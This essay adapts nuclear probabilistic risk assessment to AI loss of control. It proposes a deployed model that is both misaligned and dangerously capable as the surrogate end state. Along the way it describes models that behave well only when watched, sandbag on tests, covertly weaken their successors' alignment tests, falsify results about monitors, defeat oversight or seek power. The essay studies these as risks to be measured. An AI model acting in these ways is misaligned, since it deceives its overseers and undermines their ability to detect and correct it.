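# Defining a catastrophe-relevant AI state as misalignment combined with dangerous capability

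## Surrogate end states in risk assessment

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is a method for estimating how likely a complex system is to fail badly and how much harm the failure would do. Engineers use it mostly for accidents too rare for their rate to be calculated from past cases. Nuclear regulators rely on it, and researchers have begun to adapt it to artificial intelligence. One outcome that worries them is loss of control, in which AI systems escape human control, with consequences that could be as severe as human extinction. There are no past catastrophes of this kind to learn from, but an analyst can estimate the chance of an earlier state that would probably have to occur first, and reason separately about what would follow. The assessment then depends heavily on which earlier state the analyst picks.

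*Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016), a guide for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, reduces probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences are. The answer to the first question is a set of scenarios. Each runs from an initiating event, such as a pipe break or an earthquake, to an end state, the outcome at which the analyst stops following the sequence.

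### Event trees and fault trees

An event tree runs forward in time from an initiating event, branching at each safeguard into success or failure until every path reaches an end state. A fault tree works backward from one unwanted event at the top to the smaller failures that could produce it, joined by logic gates. Under an AND gate, the upper event happens only if everything below it happens. Under an OR gate, any one of the lower events is enough. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 as the first large-scale use of both diagrams on a complex engineered system.

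In an example with invented numbers, a reactor loses its connection to the power grid an average of 0.05 times a year. The plant has two emergency diesel generators, and each one fails if its fuel supply fails (probability 0.01) or its starter fails (0.02). The OR gate gives each generator a failure probability of about 0.03. The plant loses emergency power only if both generators fail, so the AND gate multiplies 0.03 by 0.03 and gives 0.0009. That figure goes into the event tree at the branch for emergency power. If the crew then fails to restore power in time in one case out of ten, the path to a damaged core has a frequency of 0.05 × 0.0009 × 0.1, or about 4.5 per million years. A full assessment adds up thousands of such paths.

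The multiplication holds only if the generators fail independently of each other. A single flood that reaches both would break it.

### Core damage

The public cares about deaths from reactor accidents, and the NRC states its safety goals in those terms. For an average person living near a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1 percent of their risk of prompt death from everything else. The NRC sets the same 0.1 percent limit for cancer deaths.

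Checking a plant directly against those goals takes three levels of analysis. Level 1 traces each accident to its effect on the reactor core. Level 2 analyzes the release of radioactive material from the plant, which requires physical models of how an accident unfolds after the core is damaged. Level 3 analyzes the effects on people outside the plant, usually by simulating many possible releases. Each level adds its own uncertainty to that of the level before.

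The NRC therefore uses surrogate end states, which are intermediate states whose probability analysts estimate instead of the catastrophe's. Siu and colleagues say the NRC uses them because they are easier to compute. One is core damage, in which water no longer covers the core and the fuel gets hot enough that analysts expect severe damage "involving enough of the core, if released, to result in offsite public health effects". Another is a large early release, a rapid, unmitigated escape of radioactive material from the containment (the sealed structure around the reactor) before off-site emergency measures take effect. The guideline values below come from the NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), and the plant estimates come from Siu and colleagues. All figures are per million reactor-years, where a reactor-year is one reactor running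 for one year.

| | Core damage frequency | Large early release frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Stands in for | an individual's risk of later death from cancer | an individual's risk of early death |
| Where the analysis stops | Level 1 | Level 2 |
| Guideline value | 100 | 10 |
| Range of estimates for US plants, as of 2016 | 4 to 100 | 0.08 to 30 |
| Median estimate | 50 | 3 |

The NRC applies the guideline values to proposed changes to a plant's licence, but does not treat them as hard limits. If a change would raise core damage frequency by between 1 and 10 per million reactor-years, the NRC considers it only where the plant's total is reasonably shown to be under 100 per million reactor-years. It would not normally consider a larger increase. It deliberately leaves the boundaries between these ranges imprecise because the underlying calculations are approximate.

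Core damage makes a good surrogate partly because analysts can define it physically. An NRC study of five plants, published in 1990, turned it into a water level. In a pressurized-water reactor, core damage begins when the water has dropped to the top of the active fuel and nobody expects the core to be covered again soon. Two analysts looking at the same simulated accident should agree on whether it has happened. They do have to agree on the definition first, and past studies have not always done so: some stopped at the onset of damage and others at the melting of the core. At Three Mile Island in 1979 about 40 minutes separated the two. Some analysts have argued that so short a gap makes no practical difference, but a later NRC review found that it sometimes does, depending on which safety systems the analyst assumes will still work after the water has gone. (For some reactor designs "core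 damage" has no clear meaning at all.)

Core damage is also a useful surrogate because of where it falls in an accident sequence. Widespread fuel damage comes before the large releases that harm the public, so a single number covers accidents that begin in very different ways, such as with a fire or a broken pipe. It also comes before the last barriers to a release, so an accident can be counted even if those barriers hold. Siu and colleagues count one core damage accident, Three Mile Island, in about 3,840 reactor-years of US light-water reactor operation. It released some 0.55 terabecquerels of radioactive iodine, compared with around 1.2 million at Chernobyl. A regulator who counted only large releases would have learned nothing from Three Mile Island. At Chernobyl, though, core damage and release came almost together, so core damage gave no warning of the release.

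How well a surrogate predicts the catastrophe depends on those later barriers. The ratio of the median estimates in the table suggests that roughly one core damage accident in seventeen would lead to a large early release, though this is a rough figure because the two medians come from different sets of plants. This conditional probability changes when the barriers change. For example, the containment is open during some shutdown work, and the NRC suggests that plants could use a stricter guideline for core damage in those periods, 10 per million reactor-years instead of 100. The stricter figure is the same as the ordinary guideline for a large early release, which makes sense if the open containment leaves little between a damaged core and the outside air.

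### Doubts about the number

Wortman, Kee and Kannan (2021) argue in *Is Core Damage Frequency an Informative Risk Metric?* that the usual calculation of core damage frequency makes reactors look safer than they are. The calculation multiplies the rate of initiating events by the proportion that end in core damage. Analysts estimate that proportion from how often the plant's protections are out of action over the long run. This is valid only if the protections are as likely to be working when an initiating event occurs as at any other time. Often they are not, because the event itself can disable them. Wortman and colleagues cite Fukushima Daiichi, where 12 of 13 emergency diesel generators washed away.

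Suppose that, in the invented reactor, one in a hundred of the events that cut the grid connection is a flood that also disables both generators. The chance of having no emergency power rises from 0.0009 to about 0.011, and the frequency of core damage along that path rises twelvefold, even though the generators' own reliability hasn't changed.

The gap between the true core damage frequency and the calculated one equals the long-run average covariance between the unavailability of the protections and the rate at which initiating events arrive. Wortman and colleagues reason that this covariance cannot be negative, because an initiating event may break working protections but will not repair broken ones. The calculated frequency is therefore either right or too low. They add that no data exist to measure the gap, since a plant that has never had core damage has no record of how it happens.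 They also doubt that the true frequency always exists, because a long-run average presupposes that conditions settle down, while the climate shifts and engineers keep finding and fixing faults. They conclude that regulators should drop core damage frequency and rely on prescriptive rules.

The argument is convincing that leaving a dependence out of the model makes the risk estimate too low. It is less clear that analysts leave out as much as the argument assumes. US assessments have treated fires, floods and earthquakes as initiating events since the early 1980s, and the NRC notes that PRA models explicitly include some failures in which one cause disables several components. Some errors have also made estimates too high. Siu and colleagues report that early assessments took the rates of initiating events from expert judgment and set them higher than later statistics supported. The accident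 record is too sparse to settle the matter, since one core damage accident in 3,840 reactor-years is compatible with anything from about 10 to 800 per million reactor-years, a range that includes the median plant estimate of 50. The objection is therefore a strong reason to distrust the precise value. It is a weaker reason to think that core damage is the wrong state to watch, because a regulator who moved to prescriptive rules would still want to know which accidents lead to it.

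### Deployment of a misaligned model

For AI loss of control, one candidate for the equivalent of core damage is the deployment of a misaligned model. A model is misaligned if it is disposed to pursue aims its developers did not intend, in a way that could cause harm. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that follows instructions while monitored but disregards them if it infers that the evaluator is inattentive.

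Deployment of a misaligned model is well placed to serve as a surrogate end state. Many of the feared routes to loss of control pass through it, and it comes before the last barriers, such as monitoring, limits on access, and people who can shut the system down. But no instrument measures misalignment the way a gauge measures a water level, and the model in the example would behave perfectly in every test where it believed it was being watched.

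The surrogate end state also counts weak models, which would be a problem even if misalignment were easy to detect. For example, a shopping assistant might have learned to mislead customers to keep them talking, yet be unable to carry out a plan of more than a few steps. Because the model is misaligned and deployed, the surrogate end state has occurred, but the chance of a catastrophe has barely changed. With enough such models in use, the surrogate becomes almost certain to occur, and its probability is almost useless as a measure of danger. The number of deployed misaligned models can even fall while the risk rises, as when a developer repairs fifty weak models and then releases one very capable misaligned model.

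Counting weak models makes the conditional catastrophe probability, the chance of catastrophe given that the surrogate end state has occurred, uninformative. This probability would be close to zero for most of the models counted and might be high for a few, so an average would not accurately describe any of them. Core damage largely avoids this problem because its definition includes a minimum severity. The damage must involve enough of the core to affect health outside the plant, so one overheated fuel rod does not count.

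The equivalent clause for AI concerns dangerous capability, an ability that would let a model cause severe harm if it tried. Breaking into the control systems of a power grid without human help would be an example. The capability threshold is the level of such ability at which a misaligned model starts to count, and the combined state is a deployed model that is both misaligned and above the threshold. (There is more than one way to word this.)

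Capability alone is not an adequate surrogate either. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, argue that capabilities are sources of risk rather than risks themselves, and that a capability score should be one input to a risk model. The score leaves out propensity, meaning how readily a model does something it is able to do. Two models may both be able to falsify a test log, but one might do it in one task out of ten thousand and the other in one out of twenty. The score also leaves out opportunity, meaning the access, permissions and weak safeguards that would let a harmful attempt succeed. An agent that can change its own monitoring software has more opportunity than a chatbot without tools.

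The complaint of Wortman and colleagues applies even more strongly to opportunity. A flood disables generators by accident, but a capable misaligned model might look for a safeguard it can disable. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) make the related point that AI systems in general can discover and exploit ways of failing that nobody had listed. Unlike a generator, a neural network also does not divide into parts with known failure rates. Wisakanto and colleagues therefore recommend estimating likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, rather than seeking precise probabilities.

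Evidence about capability comes mainly from tests, and a low score can understate what a model can do. The testers may have put too little effort into elicitation, which means drawing out the model's best performance, for instance by giving it a tool for running code and twenty attempts at each problem instead of one. The model may also have been sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on a test, as when a model that can answer advanced chemistry questions gets them wrong once they resemble a weapons evaluation.

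Developers can bring such evidence together in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In a safety case for a coding assistant, the developer might argue that the assistant cannot reach the company's live servers, citing the access settings and the results of attempted break-ins. A safety case can include an inability argument, which is an argument that the model could not cause the harm even if it tried. If a model fails at every stage of a simulated network attack despite thorough elicitation, its developer can begin to make this argument. Touzet and colleagues warn against using a safety case in place of a risk model, since a safety case is not meant to estimate how likely or how severe the harms are. They propose using the risk model to provide evidence for the safety case.

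Before making any estimate, the analyst must define what counts as deployment in the candidate end state. Public release clearly counts, but it is less clear whether the word covers a model that only the developer's own staff use, or one being tested with a live internet connection. Excluding these cases could leave out the greater danger, because an internal agent with write access to a company's servers may have more opportunity to cause harm than a public chatbot. The analyst must also choose a unit. Core damage frequency is a rate per reactor-year, while an AI estimate might be per model released or per year of use, which give different numbers. Jackson and colleagues prefer to assess whole systems, including their tools and interfaces, rather than stand-alone models. On that view, giving an old model a new tool could count as a new deployment. An analyst who leaves such cases undecided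 until one goes wrong will already know the outcome when deciding whether it counts.

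## Choosing the form of the definition

An analyst can define a surrogate end state for AI loss of control using up to three conditions: misalignment, dangerous capability and opportunity to act. Four definitions merit serious consideration. The first covers every deployed model that is misaligned, whatever its capabilities. The second covers every deployed model with dangerous capabilities, on the assumption that it is misaligned. The third, the combined state, requires both misalignment and dangerous capability. The fourth requires all three conditions.

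A good surrogate captures nearly all of the catastrophe risk, since the estimate omits any risk outside it. Its members are about equally dangerous, so one conditional probability of catastrophe describes them all. An analyst must also be able to estimate its frequency. These aims conflict because each extra condition makes the members more alike but leaves out some risk and adds something else to measure.

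### A hundred deployed models

In an example with invented numbers, developers have deployed 100 models. Ninety are weak, and 27 of those are misaligned. Ten are capable, and 2 of those are misaligned. A weak misaligned model has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe, a capable misaligned model has a 1 percent chance, and aligned models have none.

The expected number of catastrophes is 27 × 0.000001 = 0.000027 from the weak models and 2 × 0.01 = 0.02 from the capable ones, for a total of 0.020027. The 2 models in the combined state therefore account for 99.9 percent of the risk. An analyst who counts misalignment alone has to deal with all 29 models to cover the remaining 0.1 percent.

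The longer count also tracks changes in risk poorly. If better training halves the expected number of weak misaligned models, the count of misaligned models falls by 47 percent, but the risk falls by only 0.07 percent. If a developer instead repairs one of the two capable misaligned models, the count falls by only 3 percent, but the risk falls by half.

The 1 percent figure is an average, and the models it covers can differ in their opportunity to cause a catastrophe. For example, one of the two capable misaligned models might be an agent with write access to its developer's servers and a 1.9 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, while the other is a chatbot with no tools and a 0.1 percent chance. The four forms then compare as follows.

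| Form | Models counted | Share of the risk | Average chance of catastrophe per model | Lowest and highest chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment alone | 29 | 100% | 0.07% | 0.0001% and 1.9% |
| Capability alone | 10 | 99.9% | 0.2% | 0% and 1.9% |
| Both | 2 | 99.9% | 1% | 0.1% and 1.9% |
| Both plus opportunity | 1 | 94.9% | 1.9% | 1.9% only |

In the example, the combined state accounts for nearly all of the risk because a weak misaligned model is 10,000 times less dangerous than a capable one. If the weak models' chance of causing a catastrophe were one in ten thousand instead of one in a million, they would account for 12 percent of the risk, and at one in 1,350 they would account for half. The case for the definition is therefore weaker if weak models are more dangerous than assumed.

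### One condition at a time

A count based on misalignment alone includes every misaligned model and needs no capability threshold that could go out of date. It may also give early warning. In the example, 30 percent of the weak models are misaligned, which is some evidence about capable models if developers train them in the same way. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2021) expects a good number of warning shots before misaligned systems do very large-scale damage. A regulator could keep the count for early warning without treating it as a measure of danger.

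Much misalignment poses no threat to humanity as a whole. Carlsmith gives the example of an AI system that runs an electrical grid for two towns and, because of a flaw in its objectives, sends power to only one of them during certain storms. The other town may suffer badly, but the system does not try to acquire more computing power or stop engineers from removing it, so they can fix the problem.

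Misalignment is also harder to measure than dangerous capability. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) divided tests of AI models into those for dangerous capabilities and those for the propensity to use them harmfully, and expected the propensity tests to be harder to build. A model might say in a test that it doesn't object to being shut down, but that reveals little about what it would do if it had a real chance to prevent a shutdown.

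This difficulty is the best argument for using capability alone. Shevlane and colleagues proposed treating a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough for extreme harm, *assuming* misuse or misalignment. They listed nine such abilities, including cyberattack, deception, long-range planning and self-proliferation (breaking out, earning money and running more copies of itself). In 2023 developers had few established tests for these abilities, although ARC Evals, an evaluation team, had tested GPT-4 and Claude for self-proliferation before their wider release.

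Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, makes a similar choice for a different reason. He treats a model's capabilities as the hazard, meaning the potential source of harm, because they can serve good or bad ends. Biological knowledge, for example, can help either a medical researcher or someone building a weapon. The capability therefore comes first in the causal chain, and the harm depends on what happens next.

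In the example, an analyst who assumes that all ten capable models are misaligned expects 0.1 catastrophes instead of 0.02, five times the correct number. This assumption may be tolerable when deciding whether to add safeguards, since wrongly trusting a dangerous model could do far more harm than guarding a safe one. But it is a poor basis for estimating risk, because if developers aligned both of the misaligned models, the estimate would stay at 0.1 while the true risk fell almost to zero.

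Shevlane and colleagues also wanted strong evidence of alignment before anyone deployed a model that met their capability rule. They wrote that the first line of defence is to avoid training models with "sufficient dangerous capabilities and misalignment to pose extreme risk". They used capability as a screen to determine how much evidence about alignment a developer should collect. An analyst can apply the combined definition the same way. Screening for capability first could leave, for example, ten models to judge for alignment instead of a hundred, though those ten may well be the hardest to judge.

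### Both conditions

Carlsmith's argument is the fullest precedent for requiring both misalignment and dangerous capability. It concerns AI systems with three properties. The first is advanced capability: they outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer real power, such as hacking, scientific research or persuasion. The second is planning: they use a model of the world to choose actions that further their objectives. The third is strategic awareness: their model of the world is accurate enough to represent what they would gain from power over people. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, plans but has no strategic awareness, because it models only the game board.

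Carlsmith then asks whether problems with such systems' objectives will lead them to seek power in ways their designers did not intend. He breaks the route to catastrophe into six steps and gives each a rough, subjective probability.

| Step, by 2070 | Probability if the earlier steps hold |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build these systems | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
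| It is much harder to build ones that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| The power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5 percent. Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10 percent in 2022, and he reports that low-end and high-end inputs give results ranging from about 1 to 40 percent.

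The combined state belongs between the step about difficulty and the step about damage. Carlsmith gives it no probability of its own, but his 2021 figures put limits on it. Misaligned power-seeking cannot do a trillion dollars of damage unless a capable misaligned system is already in use, so the combined state is at least as likely as the damage: 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65, or about 14 percent by 2070. It follows that, for catastrophes that take this route, the chance of catastrophe given the combined state is at most 0.40 × 0.95, or 38 percent. (These figures are much higher than those in the 100-model example because they cover the whole world over several decades.)

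The damage itself would be a late surrogate and might miss some routes to catastrophe, although a trillion-dollar loss is far easier to recognize than a hidden disposition. Carlsmith notes that a misaligned system could gain power largely by peaceful means, such as providing valuable goods and services. It could also behave well long after deployment, while open defiance was too risky. In both cases, the combined state would have occurred at the start.

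Carlsmith limits his argument to misaligned *power-seeking*, and an analyst could add the same limit to the definition of the combined state. This would exclude the faulty grid controller. It might exclude few systems above the capability threshold, though, if Carlsmith is right that an advanced system planning strategically toward flawed objectives will usually have a reason to seek power, because power helps with almost any objective. The limit would be mostly redundant only if the threshold covers planning and strategic awareness as well as skills such as hacking, which is a good reason to include them.

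Carlsmith doubts that any capability threshold can be both necessary and sufficient for danger. He deliberately sets his own low, so it includes some systems that would not be very threatening. The combined state has the same problem, since a threshold that is too low again groups dangerous systems with much less dangerous ones, and one that is too high leaves out systems that pose a real risk.

By 2023 the pairing of the two conditions was familiar enough for *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) to restate part of Carlsmith's argument as a claim about "capable, misaligned AI systems". But none of these works treats the pair as an end state whose probability stands in for the probability of catastrophe. The combined state takes its two conditions from Carlsmith and its division of the evidence from Shevlane and colleagues, and it serves as a proxy for catastrophe,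 as core damage does for nuclear regulators. There is no standard wording to cite, so anyone who adopts this definition will have to defend each clause.

### Adding opportunity

The main advantage of adding opportunity is that permissions are much easier to inspect than dispositions. Apollo Research's *Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on access and permissions for much the same reason. It describes a "state of vulnerability", in which an AI system has enough capability, resources, access and permissions to cause loss of control, or could get them for itself. Loss of control then needs only a catalyst, which may be misalignment or a malfunction in a model whose aims are fine.

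This account leaves misalignment out of the state, which consists of capability plus opportunity. That is useful for deciding on precautions, because an operator can withdraw a permission without first finding out whether the model is misaligned. It is less useful for estimating risk, because Stix and colleagues give no probabilities or capability thresholds. They argue that unless the chance of a catalyst is zero, every deployment carries some risk and society should expect to face loss of control eventually. A small constant risk does become a near-certainty if it lasts long enough, but their argument is consistent with a wait of either five years or a million.

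Other accounts include opportunity as well as misalignment, such as the evaluation organization METR's "means, motive and opportunity". Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, list access and weak safeguards among the conditions for a catastrophe caused by an autonomous system, along with capability, autonomy, persistence and strategic competence. They warn against multiplying such factors in one formula for all AI risks, because a factor that matters for one risk may hardly matter for another. For example, a person can do severe harm with a system that has very little autonomy.

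Opportunity clearly affects the risk. It doesn't follow that it belongs in the surrogate, and there are good reasons to keep it out.

A model's capability can create its opportunity. Carlsmith compares an AI system to a contractor, Bob, whose employer pays him for his work but doesn't give him access to the company bank account. This works while Bob is bad at hacking, but if he improves, he may gain access without the employer knowing, even though his permissions haven't changed. Stix and colleagues allow for this by including systems that could acquire access for themselves, but an analyst then has to estimate what a model could break into as well as check its permissions. For a capable enough model, the opportunity condition may exclude almost nothing. Shevlane and colleagues similarly thought that a sufficiently capable and poorly aligned model might still pose an extreme risk under restricted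 deployment.

Requiring opportunity would also leave out near misses, the AI equivalents of Three Mile Island. If a developer deployed a capable misaligned model and good monitoring stopped everything it tried, the event would count as the combined state but not as a surrogate that also required weak safeguards. Such a surrogate could also start or stop occurring because someone changed a permission, even though the model stayed the same.

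Opportunity fits better in the conditional catastrophe probability. In the example, the analyst would count both capable misaligned models, then assign 1.9 percent to the agent with server access and 0.1 percent to the chatbot. This includes all of the risk and still shows the benefit of restricting access. Similarly, the NRC suggests a stricter core damage guideline for periods when the containment is open. A definition that includes opportunity may still work better for a narrower task, such as deciding which permissions to give one agent.

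Even if an analyst leaves opportunity out of the combined state, the definition of misalignment can bring it back in. Carlsmith calls a system "practically aligned" if it never misbehaves on the inputs it will actually receive. A model that would empty a bank account if it had the password is practically aligned as long as it never gets the password, so whether it counts as misaligned depends on the safeguards around it. His stricter notion, full alignment, requires good behavior on every input that is physically possible. Few models are likely to pass, because someone can nearly always contrive a situation that brings out bad behavior. The combined state needs a standard between these two. One workable standard is good behavior in any situation the model could plausibly meet during its time in use, including one where it has more access than its operators intended.

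### What the combined state leaves out

The objection that weak misaligned models matter is most persuasive when people use those models to build stronger ones. A coding assistant far too weak to attack a power grid might help write the alignment tests for its successor and covertly make them easier to pass. Shevlane and colleagues raised a related concern, suggesting that AI developers might need to test coding assistants, before using them internally, for the ability to insert subtle vulnerabilities. Carlsmith acknowledges the problem of misaligned successors but sets it aside.

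Most of this risk still passes through the combined state, because the analyst counts the successor once it is capable, misaligned and deployed. The weak assistant is an initiating event, like the broken pipe that leads to core damage. Suppose each of the 27 weak misaligned models has a one-in-a-thousand chance of making a capable successor misaligned. That adds 0.027 expected members to the combined state and, at a 1 percent risk each, raises the total risk by a little over 1 percent. The analyst will miss this increase only if they estimate the successor's chance of misalignment without considering which models helped to build it.

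This reply is weaker when a model corrupts safety research without affecting its successor. False results about a monitoring system could persuade a developer to rely on one that doesn't work. This would raise the chance of catastrophe given the combined state, but counting capable misaligned models would not reveal the increase. The best remedy is for the capability threshold to cover the ability to sabotage safety research undetected, because a model with that ability is dangerous even if it fails every hacking test.

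Weak models could also matter through their numbers. If each had a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe, 20,000 of them would carry as much risk as the two capable models in the example, and a popular assistant may run in many more copies than that. But this calculation treats every copy as a separate chance of catastrophe, which is doubtful because copies of one model share the same flaws and often the same safeguards, so they will tend to fail together. Even if each copy cheats a customer out of a few dollars and the total losses are enormous, people can still switch the assistant off.

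Cooperation between copies is a more serious possibility. Shevlane and colleagues noted that a model can make up for a missing ability by getting help from a user, a paid worker or another AI system. A thousand copies might together carry out a network attack that no single copy could manage. The capability threshold should therefore apply to the whole group, as it does when Carlsmith allows an advanced system to consist of many smaller ones interacting. Testing one copy in isolation would then not be enough to show that the group falls below the threshold.

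Large numbers of AI systems can cause some kinds of harm without cooperating or being capable as a group. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that fairly limited systems can be hard to control if they are widespread or connected to important decisions. They also describe how people could gradually hand over so much authority to AI systems that they can no longer realistically take it back. This can happen without any individual model crossing a threshold. Shevlane and colleagues left such structural risks out of scope because tests of a model reveal little about them. The combined state doesn't cover them either, and lowering the threshold wouldn't help. These risks need a separate surrogate, perhaps based on how easily an institution could go back to working without AI.

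The definition also excludes malfunction without misalignment. Chin distinguishes models that succeed at something people don't want from models that fail at something people do want. In one of Carlsmith's examples, a trading system tries to make money but loses it because it misjudges a stock. Stix and colleagues describe users who asked GPT-2 and GPT-3 about a string of text so rare that the models never used it, and got an explanation of the word "distribute". They argue that failures like this would remain even if researchers solved alignment, because nobody can rule them out in advance. A capable system that controls something vital could fail in the same way.

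Carlsmith would reply that a malfunctioning system doesn't resist correction. He compares it to nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread. People usually have time to notice the failure and contain it, so a malfunction should be much less likely to end in catastrophe than a capable misaligned model. This is convincing for most malfunctions, but much less so for a system that controls weapons, where the first error could be irreversible.

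Including malfunctions in the combined state would mix very different levels of danger, and misalignment alone was rejected as the definition for the same reason. It makes more sense to estimate the risk from malfunctions separately and add it to the total. Evidence about malfunctions is also easier to collect, because ordinary tests of accuracy and robustness apply and a malfunctioning model has no reason to hide its errors.

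The analyst still needs a rule for borderline cases, because Carlsmith admits he has no rigorous way to separate problems with a system's objectives from other problems. If a capable agent deletes its own logs, investigators may never learn whether it was hiding something or had misread an instruction. The cautious choice is to count such a case as misalignment until there is evidence otherwise, which also keeps it from being left out of both estimates.

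## Setting the capability threshold

The combined state needs a capability threshold clear enough that two analysts would agree on whether a given model meets it. An analyst can define the threshold by the tasks a model can do, by how likely the model would be to cause a catastrophe if it were misaligned, or by the defences it could overcome. The sample clauses below use invented numbers.

| Threshold stated by | A model counts if | Sample clause |
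|---|---|---|
| Tasks | s ≥ r, where s is its success rate on a chosen task and r is the required rate | With internet access and $10,000 of computing per attempt, the model takes over the test network without human help in at least 20 percent of attempts. |
| Conditional catastrophe probability | P(catastrophe, given that it is deployed, misaligned and has abilities c) ≥ p | If it were misaligned, a model with these abilities would have at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe during its time in use. |
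| Defences | w(c, d) ≥ r, where w is the chance that a model with abilities c defeats defences d | The model gets past the reference monitoring system in at least 5 percent of simulated sabotage attempts. |

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) mostly defines its capability thresholds by tasks. One way for a model to reach the "Critical" level in cybersecurity is to find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems, using tools but no human help. Testers can check for this ability before deployment, although it is harder to show that a model lacks it. A threshold based on tasks also needs a separate argument about harm. Somebody has to explain, for example, why a model that takes over a test network 20 percent of the time is dangerous and one that does so 10 percent of the time is not.

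The probability clause captures the threshold's purpose, and it still applies if models develop dangerous abilities that nobody listed. But no test measures the probability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a qualitative version, which covers AI systems that could plausibly carry out sabotage leading to "irreversibly and substantially higher odds of a later global catastrophe". Without a number for "substantially", two careful readers could disagree about whether the same system meets the threshold.

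A defence clause is useful because an attacker's ability matters only relative to the defences it faces. A model that could break into most networks today may be much less dangerous once companies have fixed the flaws it relies on. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses this approach in part, since one of its levels depends on whether a model can get around "basic oversight mechanisms". However, a defence clause can make the threshold unstable. A model could cross it because its operator switched off a monitor, which brings opportunity back into the definition. An analyst can avoid this by fixing a reference set of defences, such as the controls at a well-run AI company on a stated date. OpenAI uses a similar fixed baseline for biological weapons, comparing a model's help with the tools available in 2021. Real defences change over time, so a fixed reference needs a review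 date.

### The circularity problem

If the capability threshold is stated as a chance of catastrophe, the analyst has to estimate that chance for each model before knowing whether the model counts. The surrogate was meant to avoid this estimate. If the threshold is a test score instead, the analyst has to justify the chosen score by linking scores to harm, and a complete justification includes the same estimate.

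Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, try to link a model's benchmark score to the damage from cyberattacks. They multiply the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from each success. To use invented figures, 50 groups making 4 attempts each, with a 5 percent success rate and $20 million of damage per success, would cause $200 million of damage a year. Experts then estimate how each factor would change if the attackers had a model with a given benchmark score. If a model with a certain score would raise the success rate to 15 percent, the expected annual damage would rise to $600 million. Murray and colleagues use ranges instead of single figures and combine them by running many simulations. They want to support claims such as "a model scoring above X gives us 90 percent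 confidence that annual damage will exceed $1 billion".

The method is much harder to apply to loss of control than to cybercrime. For cybercrime, experts can take data from before AI as a baseline and adjust it, though even there Murray and colleagues find little data on harm that AI has caused. There are no comparable data on misaligned models attempting a catastrophe.

Nuclear engineers handled a milder version of this problem by working out in advance how core damage relates to public health and expressing the result as a water level.

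Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, distinguish a capability threshold from a risk threshold, which is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. US aviation rules, for example, allow failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing no more than once in a billion flight-hours. In the UK, a nuclear plant is unacceptable if its risk of killing a member of the public is above 1 in 10,000 per year, and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Koessler and colleagues recommend that AI companies define such limits, model how a capability could lead to harm, and set the capability threshold at the point where the risk would exceed the limit. Companies would then make most of their decisions by testing for that capability.

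For the combined state, a regulator might start by deciding that no model may have more than a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. Analysts assume that one model in ten is misaligned and that aligned models cause no catastrophes. If a model exactly at the limit is misaligned, its chance of causing a catastrophe is then 0.00001 / 0.1, or 1 in 10,000. Experts judge what abilities would give a misaligned model that chance, and this sets the capability threshold. The one-in-ten assumption should stay fixed afterwards. If analysts lowered it whenever alignment improved, the threshold would rise, and the same improvement would reduce the count of capable misaligned models twice, because fewer models would be misaligned and fewer of those would count as capable.

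Koessler and colleagues argue that starting from a risk threshold ties a company's decisions to what society cares about and makes it harder to adjust the acceptable risk to suit a product. It also lets companies spend their safety budgets consistently across dangers. They concede that AI risk estimates are highly unreliable, that a risk threshold gives companies a reason to produce low ones, and that someone has to decide how to weigh benefits against harms. They conclude that risk thresholds should inform capability thresholds but not determine them.

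This limits the damage from the circularity but doesn't remove it. Analysts make the doubtful estimate once, where others can criticize it, and before any model's release depends on it.

The analyst also doesn't need a full estimate. Whether a threshold captures nearly all of the risk depends on how much more dangerous some models are than others. The table groups hypothetical models by their scores on a sabotage test.

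| Test score | Expected misaligned models | Chance that each causes a catastrophe | Share of risk captured if the threshold is at the bottom of this band | Average chance per misaligned model counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80–100 | 0.5 | 1 in 100 | 78% | 1% |
| 60–80 | 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 94% | 0.4% |
| 40–60 | 3 | 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 0.14% |
| 20–40 | 6 | 1 in 100,000 | 99.8% | 0.06% |
| 0–20 | 10 | 1 in a million | 100% | 0.03% |

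If every chance in the third column were ten times too low, the shares in the fourth would stay the same, so an analyst who wants to capture at least 90 percent of the risk would still set the threshold at 60. Experts who cannot agree on whether a model has a 1 in 100 or a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe may still agree that it is about ten times as dangerous as a weaker one. The method fails if they are wrong about relative danger. If models scoring 60 to 80 were as dangerous as those above 80, a threshold at 80 would capture only 33 percent of the risk.

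### Which abilities count

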